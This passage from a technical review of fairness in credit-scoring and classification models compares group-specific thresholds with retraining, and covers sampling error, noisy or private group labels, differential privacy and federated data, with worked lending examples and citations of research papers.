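If a default costs a lender five times what a repaid loan earns, the lender breaks even when the borrower has an 83% chance of repaying. If repaying the first loan raises the borrower's chance of repaying the next one to 90%, the gain is 5 × (0.90 − 0.83), or about a third of the profit on a repaid loan.

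Whether this favours a fairer rule depends on how fairness is defined. Valdrighi and colleagues call a rule Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, if it tries to improve the worst-off group's position. Such a rule never lowers any group's acceptance rate. They prove that if lending at the break-even point has this delayed benefit, a lender that gives fairness little or no weight could choose a fairer rule that leaves at least one side better off after the first round and neither side worse off. An egalitarian rule tries to narrow the gap between groups, and can do so by refusing more people in the better-off group. The lender then loses future customers from that group, and this loss may outweigh the gain.

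The simulation applied both kinds of rule to 500,000 applicants drawn from the 2003 score distributions, 12% of them black and 88% white. A default cost the lender five times what a repaid loan earned. Repayment raised an applicant's score by 75 points, default lowered it by 150 and refusal lowered it by 50. When the lender gave fairness no weight, the cut-off for black applicants was about 655. Under the Rawlsian approach, the lender could lower that cut-off to about 580 without doing worse in the second round, and the cut-off for white applicants stayed the same. Under the egalitarian approach, the cut-off for white applicants rose from about 600 to as high as 700, and the lender did best by giving fairness no weight.

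The lender benefits only if a higher score reflects a real improvement in the borrower's ability to repay. The model assumes this by keeping the repayment rate at each score fixed. If repaying a loan improves someone's credit record but not their finances, a second loan to them is no safer than the first. The benefit also depends on the lender applying the same thresholds to the same people a second time, and the model covers only those two rounds.

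Whether borrowers gain is less clear. Valdrighi and colleagues measure unfairness in this simulation by how often the lender refuses people, so a loan that ends in default still counts in the borrower's favour until the next application. The 50-point penalty for being refused also makes risky loans look better. With it, a loan gives a person a higher expected score than a refusal if their chance of repaying is at least 44%, but without it that chance would have to be above 67%.

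Valdrighi and colleagues warn that counting mistakes, as the invented lender does, can make harm to borrowers look like an improvement. They simulated an extreme case in which repaying a loan brought no benefit and defaulting lowered a person's score by 150 points. Looser thresholds for black applicants made the lender's decisions more accurate in the second round, because more of these applicants had become bad risks and the lender was right to refuse them. The gain disappeared when the simulation counted profits and losses on actual loans instead.

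### When people respond to the rule

In both models, people's scores change because of the decisions they receive. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, consider people who change their behaviour beforehand because they know how an institution will judge them. A person might pay bills on time, for example, to have a better chance of a loan. Doing so has a cost, which differs from person to person, and a favourable decision brings a benefit, which Penn and Patty call the "stakes". The person makes the effort if

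cost ≤ stakes × (true positive rate − false positive rate).

Good behaviour raises the chance of a favourable decision by the difference between the two rates. With the invented lender's single cut-off, that difference is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 in Group A and 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 in Group B. If a loan is worth $1,000 to an applicant, someone in Group A would spend up to $500 on becoming a good risk, and someone in Group B up to $300. A less accurate score therefore gives people less reason to become good risks.

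Equalized odds removes this difference by lowering Group A's figure to $300. Demographic parity and equal opportunity leave both figures unchanged. They give Group B more loans by accepting people in band 2, which contains 30% of the group's repayers and 30% of its defaulters, so the chance of getting a loan rises by the same amount for both.

Because base rates now depend on behaviour, an institution can change them. Chouldechova's conflict between equal error rates and equal precision arises only when base rates differ. Penn and Patty show that an institution can always remove this conflict. It first equalizes the error rates with randomized decisions, then sets different stakes for each group until the base rates match. A lender might change the stakes by offering one group cheaper loans. The groups then receive the same decisions at the same rates, but a favourable decision is worth more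 to one group than to the other.

In one example, 50% of the advantaged group and 16% of the disadvantaged group would comply with a requirement without any incentive. The institution attaches no consequences to its decisions about the advantaged group and rewards the disadvantaged group enough to raise its compliance to 50%. Some inequality in stakes is unavoidable if compliance is more costly throughout the disadvantaged group. If the two groups' cost distributions cross, equal stakes can equalize compliance, though sometimes with undesirable results. In another example, large enough rewards bring compliance to 84% in both groups. In a third, the only equal stakes that work are negative, so the institution has to penalize compliance, which falls to 16% in both groups.

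These results assume that people know how likely each kind of behaviour is to earn a favourable decision, and that they want that decision whether or not it is correct. They also assume that the institution knows the distribution of costs in each group well enough to set the stakes. Penn and Patty say the model suits ongoing choices, such as paying taxes or following regulations, but not matters already settled, such as a criminal record. Lending fits only in part. People can improve their finances before they apply, but whether they repay also depends on what happens afterwards, including the terms of the loan and whether they keep their jobs.

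## What is lost by leaving the model unchanged

A developer who can retrain a model can build a fairness criterion into the training, which might produce a rule with fewer mistakes than thresholds on the original score. An institution that leaves the model unchanged loses nothing if the score is already the best possible estimate of each person's chance of a good outcome, but it can lose a great deal if the model discarded useful information. The institution can't detect that loss from a table of scores, groups and outcomes.

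### When thresholds lose nothing

The Bayes-optimal score is the true probability of the good outcome given everything the model could use, including the person's group. Hardt and colleagues prove that, for any oblivious criterion and any weighting of the two kinds of mistake, this score and the group are enough to construct the best rule that meets the criterion, even compared with rules that use the features directly.

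The proof converts a fair rule that uses every feature into one that needs only the applicant's score and group. For each applicant, the new rule picks a random person from the same group with the same score and applies the decision that the original rule would give that person. At each score in each group, the two rules accept the same share of people. They also accept the same shares of repayers and defaulters, because people with the same Bayes-optimal score and group are equally likely to repay, whatever their other features. The two rules therefore have the same expected loss, selection rates and error rates, and they meet the same oblivious criteria.

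For example, 100 people in one group might have a score of 0.60, of whom 40 own their homes and 60 rent. The designer's rule accepts only the owners. If the score is Bayes-optimal, 60% of owners and 60% of renters repay, so the rule accepts 24 repayers and 16 defaulters. The new rule gives each of the 100 people a 40% chance of a loan and also accepts 24 repayers and 16 defaulters on average.

Now suppose that 75% of the owners and 50% of the renters repay. The score of 0.60 is still right on average, but it misses a difference that the features would show. Accepting the 40 owners now brings in 30 repayers and 10 defaulters. A rule that uses only the score and the group can't distinguish owners from renters, so if it accepts 40 people, only 24 of them will still repay on average.

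The theorem has two conditions that matter in practice. First, the score must take account of the group. A credit model that is not allowed to use race or sex will not meet this condition if a feature predicts repayment differently in different groups. Second, the criterion must be oblivious. A requirement to treat people with similar features similarly is not oblivious, and swapping features could violate it.

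### When the score is only close

Real scores are never exactly Bayes-optimal, so Hardt and colleagues also bound the loss from using an imperfect one. For equalized odds and equal opportunity, with losses measured on a scale from 0 to 1,

loss of the best rule from the actual score ≤ loss of the best possible fair rule + 2√2 × d,

where d is the conditional Kolmogorov distance between the actual score and the Bayes-optimal one. To find it, choose a cut-off and look at one group's repayers. Work out what share of them scores above the cut-off under each of the two scores, and take the difference. Repeat this for every cut-off, for the group's defaulters, and for the other group. The largest difference is d.

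In ROC space, using the actual score instead of the Bayes-optimal one moves a group's point by at most d horizontally and d vertically, or √2 × d in a straight line. The two groups may move in different directions, but Hardt and colleagues show that both can still reach the same point within 2d of the best rule's point. The loss changes by at most √2 times the distance between two points, so it increases by at most 2√2 × d.

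With d = 0.02, the bound allows the invented lender about 85 extra mistakes on its 1,500 applicants. The limit is lower if the lender cares only about the number of mistakes. The lender can always find a common point where, compared with the best possible rule, the false positive rate is at most d higher and the true positive rate is at most d lower. This raises the share of mistakes by at most d, which is 30 extra mistakes for these applicants.

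The bound explains why accurate scores are safe to adjust, but a lender can't use it as a test, because nobody knows the Bayes-optimal score. The distance can also overstate the loss. A score that ranks everyone in a group correctly but gives the wrong probabilities may be far from the Bayes-optimal score, even though thresholds on it work just as well.

### A model that keeps only the group

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs a case in which adjusting a model after training fails completely. In one version, 500 of 1,000 people have the good outcome. Group 1 contains 90% of the people with the good outcome and Group 2 contains 90% of those with the bad outcome, so group membership predicts the outcome with 90% accuracy. A yes-or-no feature predicts it with 80% accuracy and, among people with the same outcome, is equally common in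 both groups.

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Share with good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, feature present | 360 | 10 | 97% |
| Group 1, feature absent | 90 | 40 | 69% |
| Group 2, feature present | 40 | 90 | 31% |
| Group 2, feature absent | 10 | 360 | 3% |

Accepting everyone with the feature satisfies equalized odds, because the true positive rate is 0.80 in both groups (360 of 450 and 40 of 50) and the false positive rate is 0.20 in both. Overall, 20% of the decisions are wrong.

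Training a model to output yes or no with as few errors as possible produces a different rule. Most people in both rows for Group 1 have the good outcome, and most people in both rows for Group 2 have the bad one, so the model accepts all of Group 1 and rejects all of Group 2. Only 10% of its answers are wrong, but they don't depend on the feature.

Everyone in Group 1 has a "yes" and everyone in Group 2 has a "no", so an institution that receives these answers can't use them to distinguish between members of the same group. It can equalize the error rates only by giving everyone the same chance of acceptance. Half of its decisions will then be wrong whatever chance it picks, compared with 20% if it could have used the feature.

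A full probability score avoids the failure. The Bayes-optimal scores, listed as percentages in the last column, still show who has the feature. With one cut-off between 69% and 97% for Group 1 and another between 3% and 31% for Group 2, the institution can accept exactly the people with the feature, without randomization.

The difference comes from the loss, the penalty that training minimizes. If a model outputs only yes or no, distinguishing a 97% chance from a 69% chance doesn't reduce its errors, because both lead to "yes". If it is trained to minimize the squared difference between its score and the outcome, the distinction does help. Giving everyone in Group 1 a score of 0.90 produces an average squared error of 0.090 in that group, and using the feature as well lowers it to 0.075. Woodworth and colleagues note that any strictly convex loss, such as squared error, avoids the problem.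 The hinge loss, which some common classifiers use, is convex but not strictly convex, and it leads to the same failure as counting errors.

Minimizing squared error keeps the feature in the model only if the developer lets the model use both the feature and the group. Developers often restrict a model to keep it from fitting chance patterns in limited training data. If the model may use only one variable, training selects the group, which is the better predictor. The model then gives 0.90 to everyone in Group 1 and 0.10 to everyone in Group 2, so the adjusted rule is again a constant.

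A limit on the size of a linear model's weights can have the same effect. Suppose the absolute values of the two weights can add up to at most 0.3. The model with the lowest squared error puts the whole 0.3 on the group, which gives Group 1 a score of 0.65 and Group 2 a score of 0.35. After correction for equalized odds, everyone gets 0.5 and the squared error is 0.25. A model that put the whole 0.3 on the feature would have been fair, with a squared error of 0.18.

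None of this contradicts the optimality theorem, since the one-variable score is far from the Bayes-optimal one. The score is also perfectly calibrated within groups, which a buyer might find reassuring: exactly 90% of the people who score 0.90 have the good outcome. The buyer would need the features to find out what information is missing from the score.

The example relies on the group being the best predictor. A vendor that leaves the group out of its model would have to use the feature, unless something else, such as a postcode, stood in for the group. Woodworth and colleagues prove that if a yes-or-no model's error rates differ between groups by at most α, adjusting it for equalized odds adds at most α to its share of mistakes. The invented lender's original gap was 0.20, so the adjustment could add at most 300 mistakes, and it added 100. In the counterexample the gap is 1, so the limit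 offers no protection.

Woodworth and colleagues conclude that developers should generally consider fairness during training. They propose training a model under an approximate version of equalized odds on half the data, then using the other half to correct the gaps that remain. They also prove that finding the best fair yes-or-no model is computationally hard, so they suggest a weaker condition, based on correlations, that makes training feasible for linear models.

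### Unprocessing 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt tested on a large scale whether such failures happen with real data. They argue that earlier comparisons had treated thresholds unfairly in two ways. Researchers usually compared thresholds that achieved exact equality with other methods that achieved it only approximately, and requiring exact equality lowers accuracy more. They also compared methods built on different underlying models, so a new method could do better just because its model predicted better.

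Cruz and Hardt dealt with the first problem by allowing thresholds the same gap as the competing method, using the linear program described earlier. For the second, they introduced "unprocessing", which takes a model trained to be fair and resets its threshold for each group to maximize accuracy alone. The result shows how accurate the model's scores are without the fairness requirement.

Suppose one model is 83% accurate with a large gap in error rates between groups, and a fairness-trained model is 80% accurate with a small gap. Neither is better on both counts. If unprocessing raises the second model's accuracy only to 81%, its scores are probably worse than the first model's. Adjusting the first model's thresholds to reach the same small gap should then give at least 80% accuracy.

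The main experiments used five prediction tasks from US census surveys: income, commuting time, public health insurance, moving house and employment. The groups were the four largest racial categories in the data. For each task, Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models, 50 for each of 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. Some models used no fairness method, while others used methods that change the data or the training. Cruz and Hardt also repeated the five tasks with only the two largest groups and added a survey of medical spending, for a total of 11 evaluation scenarios, six datasets and 11,000 models.

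For each task, they unprocessed every model and selected the one with the highest accuracy on a validation set. They then set thresholds on that model for each permitted gap, in steps of 0.01, and compared the results with all 1,000 original models on separate test data. In every scenario, setting thresholds on the most accurate model matched or beat every other method at every level of fairness, within statistical error.

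Fairness training can still be useful. In three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method. For commuting time and employment, the method removed correlations between the features and race before training. For moving house, it searched over differently weighted versions of the training problem. Cruz and Hardt infer that these methods helped by producing more accurate scores. Longer computation may be part of the reason, since one leading fairness method took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model.

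The experiments used only tabular data, where each person is a row of recorded facts such as age and education, and not images or text. Cruz and Hardt suspect that standard algorithms already come close to the Bayes-optimal score on tabular data, which would explain why they saw nothing like Woodworth and colleagues' example. They could include only methods with usable public code, which excludes most proposed methods.

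The greater limitation for a lender with one vendor is that it has only one score, whereas Cruz and Hardt could choose the best of 1,000 models. In the two tasks that they plot in most detail, no model based on logistic regression, a simple and widely used technique, came close to the best combinations of accuracy and fairness. A lender that buys such a score can set its thresholds perfectly and still do much worse than a competitor with a better score. It could ask several vendors to score the same past cases, then compare how accurate each score is when used with the best threshold for each group. The lender also needs to know each applicant's group when it applies the thresholds, whereas training can produce a model that doesn't need this information.

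A good score doesn't guarantee that thresholds will narrow the gap between groups in practice. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer to models in eight evaluations, including lending, health care and education. When selection rates initially differed by more than 0.2, thresholds reduced the disparity in 9 of 14 cases. When they differed by less than 0.05, thresholds increased it in 3 of 4. All five failures in the large-gap cases disappeared when Narla either excluded very small groups or set the thresholds on data the model had not trained on. Those failures came from measurement, so retraining the model would not have been the obvious fix.

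### More than two possible decisions

A single cut-off cannot describe a decision with more than two possible outcomes, such as which of several loan products to offer or which of dozens of occupations to assign to a biography on a recruitment site. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, generalize thresholds to these decisions for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds.

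Without a fairness requirement, the best choice is the option with the lowest expected loss, which usually means the one most likely to be correct. Xian and Zhao add a surcharge or discount to each option that depends on the person's group. If x stands for a person's features and y for an option, the rule picks the y with the smallest value of

expected loss(x, y) + sum over groups k of [probability that x belongs to k × w(y, k)],

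where w(y, k) is the adjustment to option y for group k. A linear program finds these adjustments from a sample of cases.

Suppose a model gives someone a 45% chance of being a surgeon, 40% of being a physician and 15% of being a nurse. The expected losses are 0.55, 0.60 and 0.85, so the rule predicts surgeon, which has the lowest loss. If the rule predicts surgeon too often for the person's group, a surcharge of 0.08 raises the loss for surgeon to 0.63, and the prediction changes to physician. With only two options, the adjustments work like group-specific thresholds. For example, a discount of 0.10 on acceptance lowers a group's cut-off from 50% to 45%.

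When a person's group is unknown, the formula can still be used by weighting each group's adjustment by the estimated probability that the person belongs to that group. Estimating this probability normally requires the person's features, so this version is of little use to a buyer that receives only scores. For equal opportunity and equalized odds, a "group" in the formula means a combination of group and outcome, because those criteria compare people with the same outcome.

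Xian and Zhao prove that if the model's estimated losses are wrong, the extra loss is at most the average size of the errors for each option, summed over the options. Errors in predicting group membership are more troublesome because they can leave a larger gap between groups than the user allowed, and because the bound on the extra loss grows as the allowed gap shrinks. The fairness guarantee still holds when membership predictions are imperfect, if they are right on average among people with the same predictions and expected losses.

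Xian and Zhao also cite a 2023 result by Globus-Harris and colleagues showing that post-processing can match fairness training even if the score isn't Bayes-optimal. The score only has to be "multicalibrated" with respect to the models the developer might have trained, which means roughly that it is accurate on average within every set of people those models could pick out. The one-variable score in Woodworth and colleagues' example fails this condition because it gives 0.90 to people in Group 1 with the feature, 97% of whom have the good outcome. A buyer without the features can't check for such errors, though a vendor can.

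*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar form for the best fair rule without assuming that scores vary continuously. The paper turns this form into two methods, one for training and one for adjusting a finished model, and proves that both approach the best possible trade-off as the data grow and the estimates used improve. The adjustment method, like Xian and Zhao's rule for unknown groups, needs a second model that predicts group membership from the features.

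An institution can also use both methods on the same model, training it until the gap falls below a chosen level and then adjusting its outputs. In tests on income data and data from a Brazilian school-leaving exam, the combination usually performed between the two methods used alone. An institution that has already adjusted its outputs well therefore shouldn't expect much from adding fairness training of this kind.

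### Estimating the best possible trade-off

To find out what it loses by leaving its model unchanged, an institution needs to know how well the best possible model could do. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) estimates this without features or further training. The method needs each person's group and a "soft label", the probability that the person has the good outcome.

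If the probability is 0.7, accepting the person is a mistake with probability 0.3 and refusing is a mistake with probability 0.7. Averaging over everyone gives the expected share of mistakes for any pair of thresholds, even before anyone knows the outcomes. For demographic parity, the best thresholds have the form

½ + λ / (2 × share of people in the favoured group) for the favoured group

½ − λ / (2 × share of people in the other group) for the other group.

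The number λ sets the strength of the correction. With two-thirds of people in the favoured group and λ = 0.05, the thresholds are 0.5375 and 0.425, so the smaller group's threshold moves twice as far from 0.5. Sharma and colleagues try different values of λ, halving the range each time, and record the gap and the error rate for each. These points trace the best possible trade-off between the two. Sharma and colleagues also give a corresponding formula for equal opportunity.

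They tested the method on artificial data with known probabilities, on images that many people had labelled, and on census income data with probabilities from a logistic regression model. At the same gap, its curve had lower error than three established fairness methods. A fourth method, available only for demographic parity, often gave an even lower curve, but it calculates a different, looser limit that may be impossible for any real classifier to reach.

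A developer with reliable probabilities could use the method to measure how much room for improvement is left. For a buyer of scores, this is circular, because its only probabilities usually come from the score it wants to judge. The invented lender could replace each band with the group's repayment rate, but this would show only the best trade-off for the four bands. If a band with a 57% repayment rate mixes people with a 90% chance of repaying and people with a 30% chance, the lender's estimate won't reflect what a better model could achieve. An independent source of probabilities, such as a second vendor or a model built on the lender's own records, would solve this.

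Sharma and colleagues cover two groups, two outcomes, and the criteria of demographic parity and equal opportunity. Their guarantees assume correct probabilities and a value of λ fixed in advance, whereas the search chooses λ from the data. Results on census data suggest that the method tolerates some error in the probabilities, but no theory yet covers that case.

### Where retraining still wins

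Retraining has its clearest advantage when the existing model has discarded information that retraining can restore. This includes models trained only to output yes or no and models too simple to use the relevant features. The developer doesn't necessarily have to train for fairness. In Woodworth and colleagues' example, it is enough to train an ordinary model that outputs accurate probabilities and then adjust the thresholds. A buyer who gets only yes-or-no answers should therefore ask for the underlying probabilities before asking for a fairer model. Many models calculate a score before converting it into an answer, though the score may add little information if the model was trained with the hinge loss.

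Training can also reach higher accuracy than post-processing when the institution can't use people's groups at the time of the decision. Xian and Zhao compared methods in this situation on income, reoffending and occupation data, including a task with 28 occupations and nearly 400,000 biographies. In most cases, especially with more than two options, the training methods couldn't make the gaps as small as post-processing could. Xian and Zhao attribute this mainly to the difficulty of the training problem. One method trains two parts of a model against each other and is often unstable, and another has to train and combine many models. An institution that needs a very small gap will therefore usually do better by adjusting the outputs, though one that can tolerate a moderate gap may still prefer retraining.

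A lender may also want to change how many people it accepts after the system is in use. If training has produced a score that itself satisfies equalized odds, any single cut-off on it does too, so the lender can move the cut-off without violating the criterion. With group-specific thresholds, it has to calculate a new set each time. Xian and Zhao describe it as an open problem to find an adjusted score that is both as accurate as possible and fair at every cut-off.

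Calculating new thresholds does at least take far less computation than retraining the model. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) trains the scoring functions once and re-estimates only the group thresholds when the user wants a different balance between fairness and accuracy.

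## Estimating the joint distribution from limited, noisy or private data

The lender's sixteen counts come from a sample of 1,500 borrowers, and another sample would have produced different counts, but all the thresholds so far were calculated as if the counts were exact. The lender may also have some people's groups wrong, or have only a table with noise added to protect privacy. And it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

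### Sampling error

Under the single cut-off, the gap in true positive rates is 0.20. A rate p estimated from n people has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.020 for Group A's 500 repayers and 0.035 for Group B's 200. Combining the two gives a standard error of about 0.04 for the gap, so the true gap probably lies between 0.12 and 0.28. The false positive rates are equal in the records, but among all applicants they could differ by up to 0.06 in either direction.

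This uncertainty makes the adjusted thresholds also uncertain. The equal opportunity rule gives both groups a rate of exactly 0.70 in the records, but the gap between their rates among all applicants has a standard error of about 0.03.

Woodworth and colleagues point out that no finite sample can show that two error rates are exactly equal. They propose a test for a gap of at least α, which raises an alarm if the gap in the sample is above α/2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the test correctly tells a rule with no gap from one with a gap of α or more, provided that

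n > 16 × ln(32/δ) / (α² × smallest cell share).

A cell is a combination of group and outcome, such as Group B's repayers. If the smallest cell holds 10% of the records, the formula requires about 103,000 records for α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The lender's smallest cell holds 13%, so the lender would need about 78,000 records, 52 times as many as it has.

This number is pessimistic because the formula holds for any true rates and uses loose inequalities. By the usual normal approximation, about 5,000 records in the lender's proportions would be enough.

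However, the smallest cell does matter most, as the formula implies. Another 1,000 records on Group A would lower the standard error of the lender's gap only from 0.041 to 0.038, while another 500 on Group B would lower it to 0.032. Large datasets can also contain small cells. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that predicts pneumonia after surgery on about 34,000 operations at US veterans' hospitals. The share of cases the model caught was an estimated 18 percentage points lower among women than among men, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 to 34. Fewer than one patient in ten was a woman and only about 2% of patients developed pneumonia, so the women's rate was probably based on no more than 60 cases.

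The buyer should also set thresholds on data that the vendor did not use to train the model. A model partly memorizes its training cases, so its scores separate repayers from defaulters better among those people than among new applicants, and the difference may be larger for a small group. A model that had memorized every outcome would appear to make no errors in either group and so to need no adjustment. If the vendor trained its model on the buyer's own past cases, the buyer should set thresholds on later ones. It then needs a separate set of records to check the result, because it chose the thresholds to make the gap in error rates between groups zero in the records it used to set them.

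### Errors in group labels

Suppose the lender records the wrong group for a random 20% of people. It then labels 440 repayers as Group A, 40 of whom belong to Group B. The single cut-off accepts 300 of the 440, or 68%, and 150 of the 260 repayers labelled as Group B, or 58%. The gap between the groups' acceptance rates therefore appears to be 0.10 instead of the true 0.20.

If the lender keeps its cut-off for Group A and closes the apparent gap, it accepts 40% of Group B applicants in band 2 instead of 67%. This correction is too weak, but it reduces the real gap from 0.20 to 0.08, as long as the lender knows each new applicant's true group.

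Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, prove that errors like these can't make matters worse. Their result covers two groups and yes-or-no predictions that an institution adjusts for equalized odds. It has two conditions:

- among people with the same group and outcome, errors in the label are unrelated to the prediction;
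- among people with the same outcome, the share of Group A with a wrong label and the share of Group B with a wrong label add up to at most 1, and neither share equals 1.

If both conditions hold, the adjustment does not widen either error-rate gap. If either fails, the adjustment can increase unfairness, and Awasthi and colleagues give counterexamples in which a moderate violation of the first condition or a tiny violation of the second is enough. In their experiments, rules fitted to wrong labels usually made no more mistakes than rules fitted to the right ones. A likely reason is that wrong labels lead to a weaker correction, which changes fewer decisions.

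The second condition allows plenty of error. The first is easy to violate when an institution guesses people's groups from other information. Awasthi and colleagues think it plausibly holds if the institution guesses race from surnames and creditworthiness from income. Guessing race from addresses is riskier if the score also depends on addresses.

Suppose the lender labels 50 of Group B's repayers, a quarter of the total, as Group A because they live in areas where most people belong to Group A, and every other label is right. If the lender accepts all 50, the true positive rates appear to be 0.73 in Group A and 0.33 in Group B. Closing that gap would raise Group B's real rate to about 0.80, well above Group A's real rate of 0.70. If the lender refuses all 50, Group B appears to have the higher rate, 0.67 against 0.64, and the lender would see no reason to change anything.

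### Private group labels

Borrowers may not want a lender to know their group, and a lender may prefer not to hold the information. Randomized response, an old technique from survey research, lets people give a useful answer without revealing the truth. With k groups, each person reports their real group with probability

e^ε / (k − 1 + e^ε)

and each other group with probability 1 / (k − 1 + e^ε). The number ε sets the strength of the privacy, and a smaller ε means more privacy. With two groups and ε = 1.39, people tell the truth 80% of the time, so nobody who reads an answer can be certain of that person's group.

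The lender then has the same table as when 20% of its labels were wrong, with one important difference: it knows the error rate. Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020), in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, use this to recover the true error rates. If x is the real number of repayers in Group A, out of 700 repayers altogether, the number who report Group A should be about

0.8x + 0.2(700 − x) = 440,

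which gives x = 500. The lender accepts 300 repayers who report Group A and 450 repayers in all, so the same equation with 300 and 450 gives 350 accepted repayers who really belong to Group A. The true positive rate is 350/500 = 0.70, as it should be. With more than two groups, Mozannar and colleagues solve a set of such equations by inverting a matrix.

Privacy makes the estimate less certain. The standard error of the lender's gap rises from 0.04 to 0.07, about as much as if the lender had lost two-thirds of its records. Mozannar and colleagues' bound on the error grows with the square of (k − 2 + e^ε) / (e^ε − 1). For two groups (k = 2), this ratio rises from 1.6 at ε = 1 to 10.5 at the stricter setting of ε = 0.1, which makes the bound 44 times as large.

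Applying the thresholds is harder than estimating the rates if new applicants also give randomized answers. A lender that treated the answers as true would again accept 40% of the people in band 2 who report Group B, and would find no gap in its own data. The real gap would be 0.12, because some people in Group B report Group A and miss out, while some in Group A report Group B and benefit. Mozannar and colleagues warn that this naive use of post-processing fails, and they adapt the method to equalize the real groups' rates. In the example, the lender would have to accept everyone in band 2 who reports Group B, which would make the real true positive rate 0.74 in both groups.

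### Adding noise to the table

Randomized response hides only the group, whereas differential privacy in its usual form protects a person's whole record, including the score and the outcome. A procedure is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 1, this limit is about 2.7.

The lender can meet this standard by adding random noise to each of the sixteen counts before sharing the table. Each borrower adds one to a single count, so noise from a Laplace distribution (symmetric, with a sharp peak at zero) with scale 1/ε is enough. At ε = 1, the noise moves Group B's estimated true positive rate by about 0.7 percentage points, compared with a sampling error of 3.5 points. At ε = 0.1, it moves the rate by 7 points.

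Privacy noise matters most for small groups, because its effect on a rate is inversely proportional to the number of people, while sampling error shrinks only with the square root of that number. With four bands and a true positive rate near one half, the noise exceeds sampling error only in groups with fewer than about 8 repayers at ε = 1, or fewer than about 800 at ε = 0.1.

The adjuster can try any number of thresholds on the noisy table without weakening the privacy guarantee. Publishing another table does weaken it, so a borrower who appears in two tables, each released at ε = 1, has a combined guarantee of only ε = 2.

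The first private version of Hardt and colleagues' method, in *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (2018), protected only the group label. Later work protects complete records and extends the approach to other kinds of prediction. *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) adjusts predictions of a quantity, such as a student's grade average, so that their distribution is the same in every group. The method divides the predictions into bins, counts the people from each group in each bin, and adds Laplace noise to the counts. It then finds a common distribution as close as possible to those of all the groups, and changes each group's predictions as little as possible to match it. Some of the changes are random, as with coarse score bands.

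Narrower bins preserve more detail in the predictions, but each holds fewer people, so sampling error and noise have more effect. Using fewer bins always favours fairness. With a single bin, everyone gets the same prediction, which is perfectly fair but useless for telling people apart.

Xian and colleagues tested the method on about 22,000 law school records and on crime figures for about 2,000 US communities. The smallest group had only 628 training cases in the first dataset and 679 in the second, yet the privacy protection made little difference until they set ε to 0.1 or used very many bins. To isolate the effect of the adjustment, they applied the method to the true outcomes instead of a model's predictions, so the tests leave out any errors a real model would add.

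Earlier theoretical work, summarized by Xian and colleagues, suggested that privacy and fairness conflict. If a private procedure can produce a rule from one dataset, it must have some chance of producing the same rule from a dataset that differs by one person, and that rule may be exactly fair on the first dataset but not on the second. A fully private procedure therefore cannot guarantee exact fairness on its own data unless it gives everyone the same prediction. This limit matters little in practice, because sampling error rules out exact fairness in the population anyway. Private methods aim instead for approximate fairness with high probability.

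*Fairness Meets Privacy* (Say, Denis and Pinot, 2025) does this for decisions with several options. Its method, DP2DP, starts from a privately trained model and learns an adjustment to each option for each of two groups, much like Xian and Zhao's surcharges and discounts. It adds noise at every step of the search for these adjustments. The method aims at demographic parity, which doesn't depend on outcomes, so it can use records of people whose outcomes are unknown. With N such records, the error in fairness shrinks in proportion to log(N)/√N. The best methods without privacy achieve 1/√N, so Say and colleagues conclude that privacy adds almost no error here.

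For yes-or-no decisions, Xue and Yu (2026), in *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy*, need only one random number to set the thresholds. They calculate the gap in selection rates for every possible strength of correction, which gives a falling curve, and shift the whole curve up or down by the random number. The method then picks the weakest correction that brings the shifted curve within the permitted gap. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the true gap exceeds the permitted one by at most

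1/√N + 1/(Nε).

With 10,000 records and ε = 1, the first term, from sampling, is 0.01, and the second, from privacy, is 0.0001.

### Data held by several institutions

Banks or hospitals may each have too few records to set reliable thresholds and be unable to pool them. In *A Post-Processing-Based Fair Federated Learning Framework* (2025), institutions train a shared model without exchanging their data, then each applies Hardt and colleagues' correction to its own records. Each can choose its own fairness criterion. However, each correction is still estimated from one institution's small sample, and equal rates within every institution don't guarantee equal rates overall. Suppose one bank accepts 80% of repayers in both groups and another accepts 50% in both. If 80% of Group A's repayers apply to the first bank and 80% of Group B's apply to the second, the overall true positive rates are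 0.74 for Group A and 0.56 for Group B.

Closing such a gap requires combining the institutions' figures. In *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025), each institution sends a central server the frequencies of its predictions, outcomes and groups, and the server uses them to solve a linear program for fair decisions. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) describes PrivFairFL-Post, which gives the data more protection. Institutions send encrypted data to several servers, which jointly construct a noisy ROC curve for each group, calculate the best thresholds and send them back.

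Xue and Yu's method for several institutions protects privacy with noise, without encryption. Checking 1,024 candidate thresholds separately would greatly weaken privacy, because one person's record can affect hundreds of the answers. Each institution instead arranges its counts in a tree. The top level splits the range of scores in two, the next splits each half in two, and so on for ten levels. A person then affects only one count at each level, and the number of people above any threshold is the sum of at most ten counts. The server combines the noisy trees, giving more weight to institutions with more records or weaker privacy requirements. It also smooths the estimated gap where noise has made it rise when it should fall. Xue and Yu prove that the result comes close to the permitted gap, though less close than with a single database.

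### Outcomes the lender never sees

A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If it used to be stricter with one group, its records misrepresent that group, and thresholds based on those records continue the stricter treatment.

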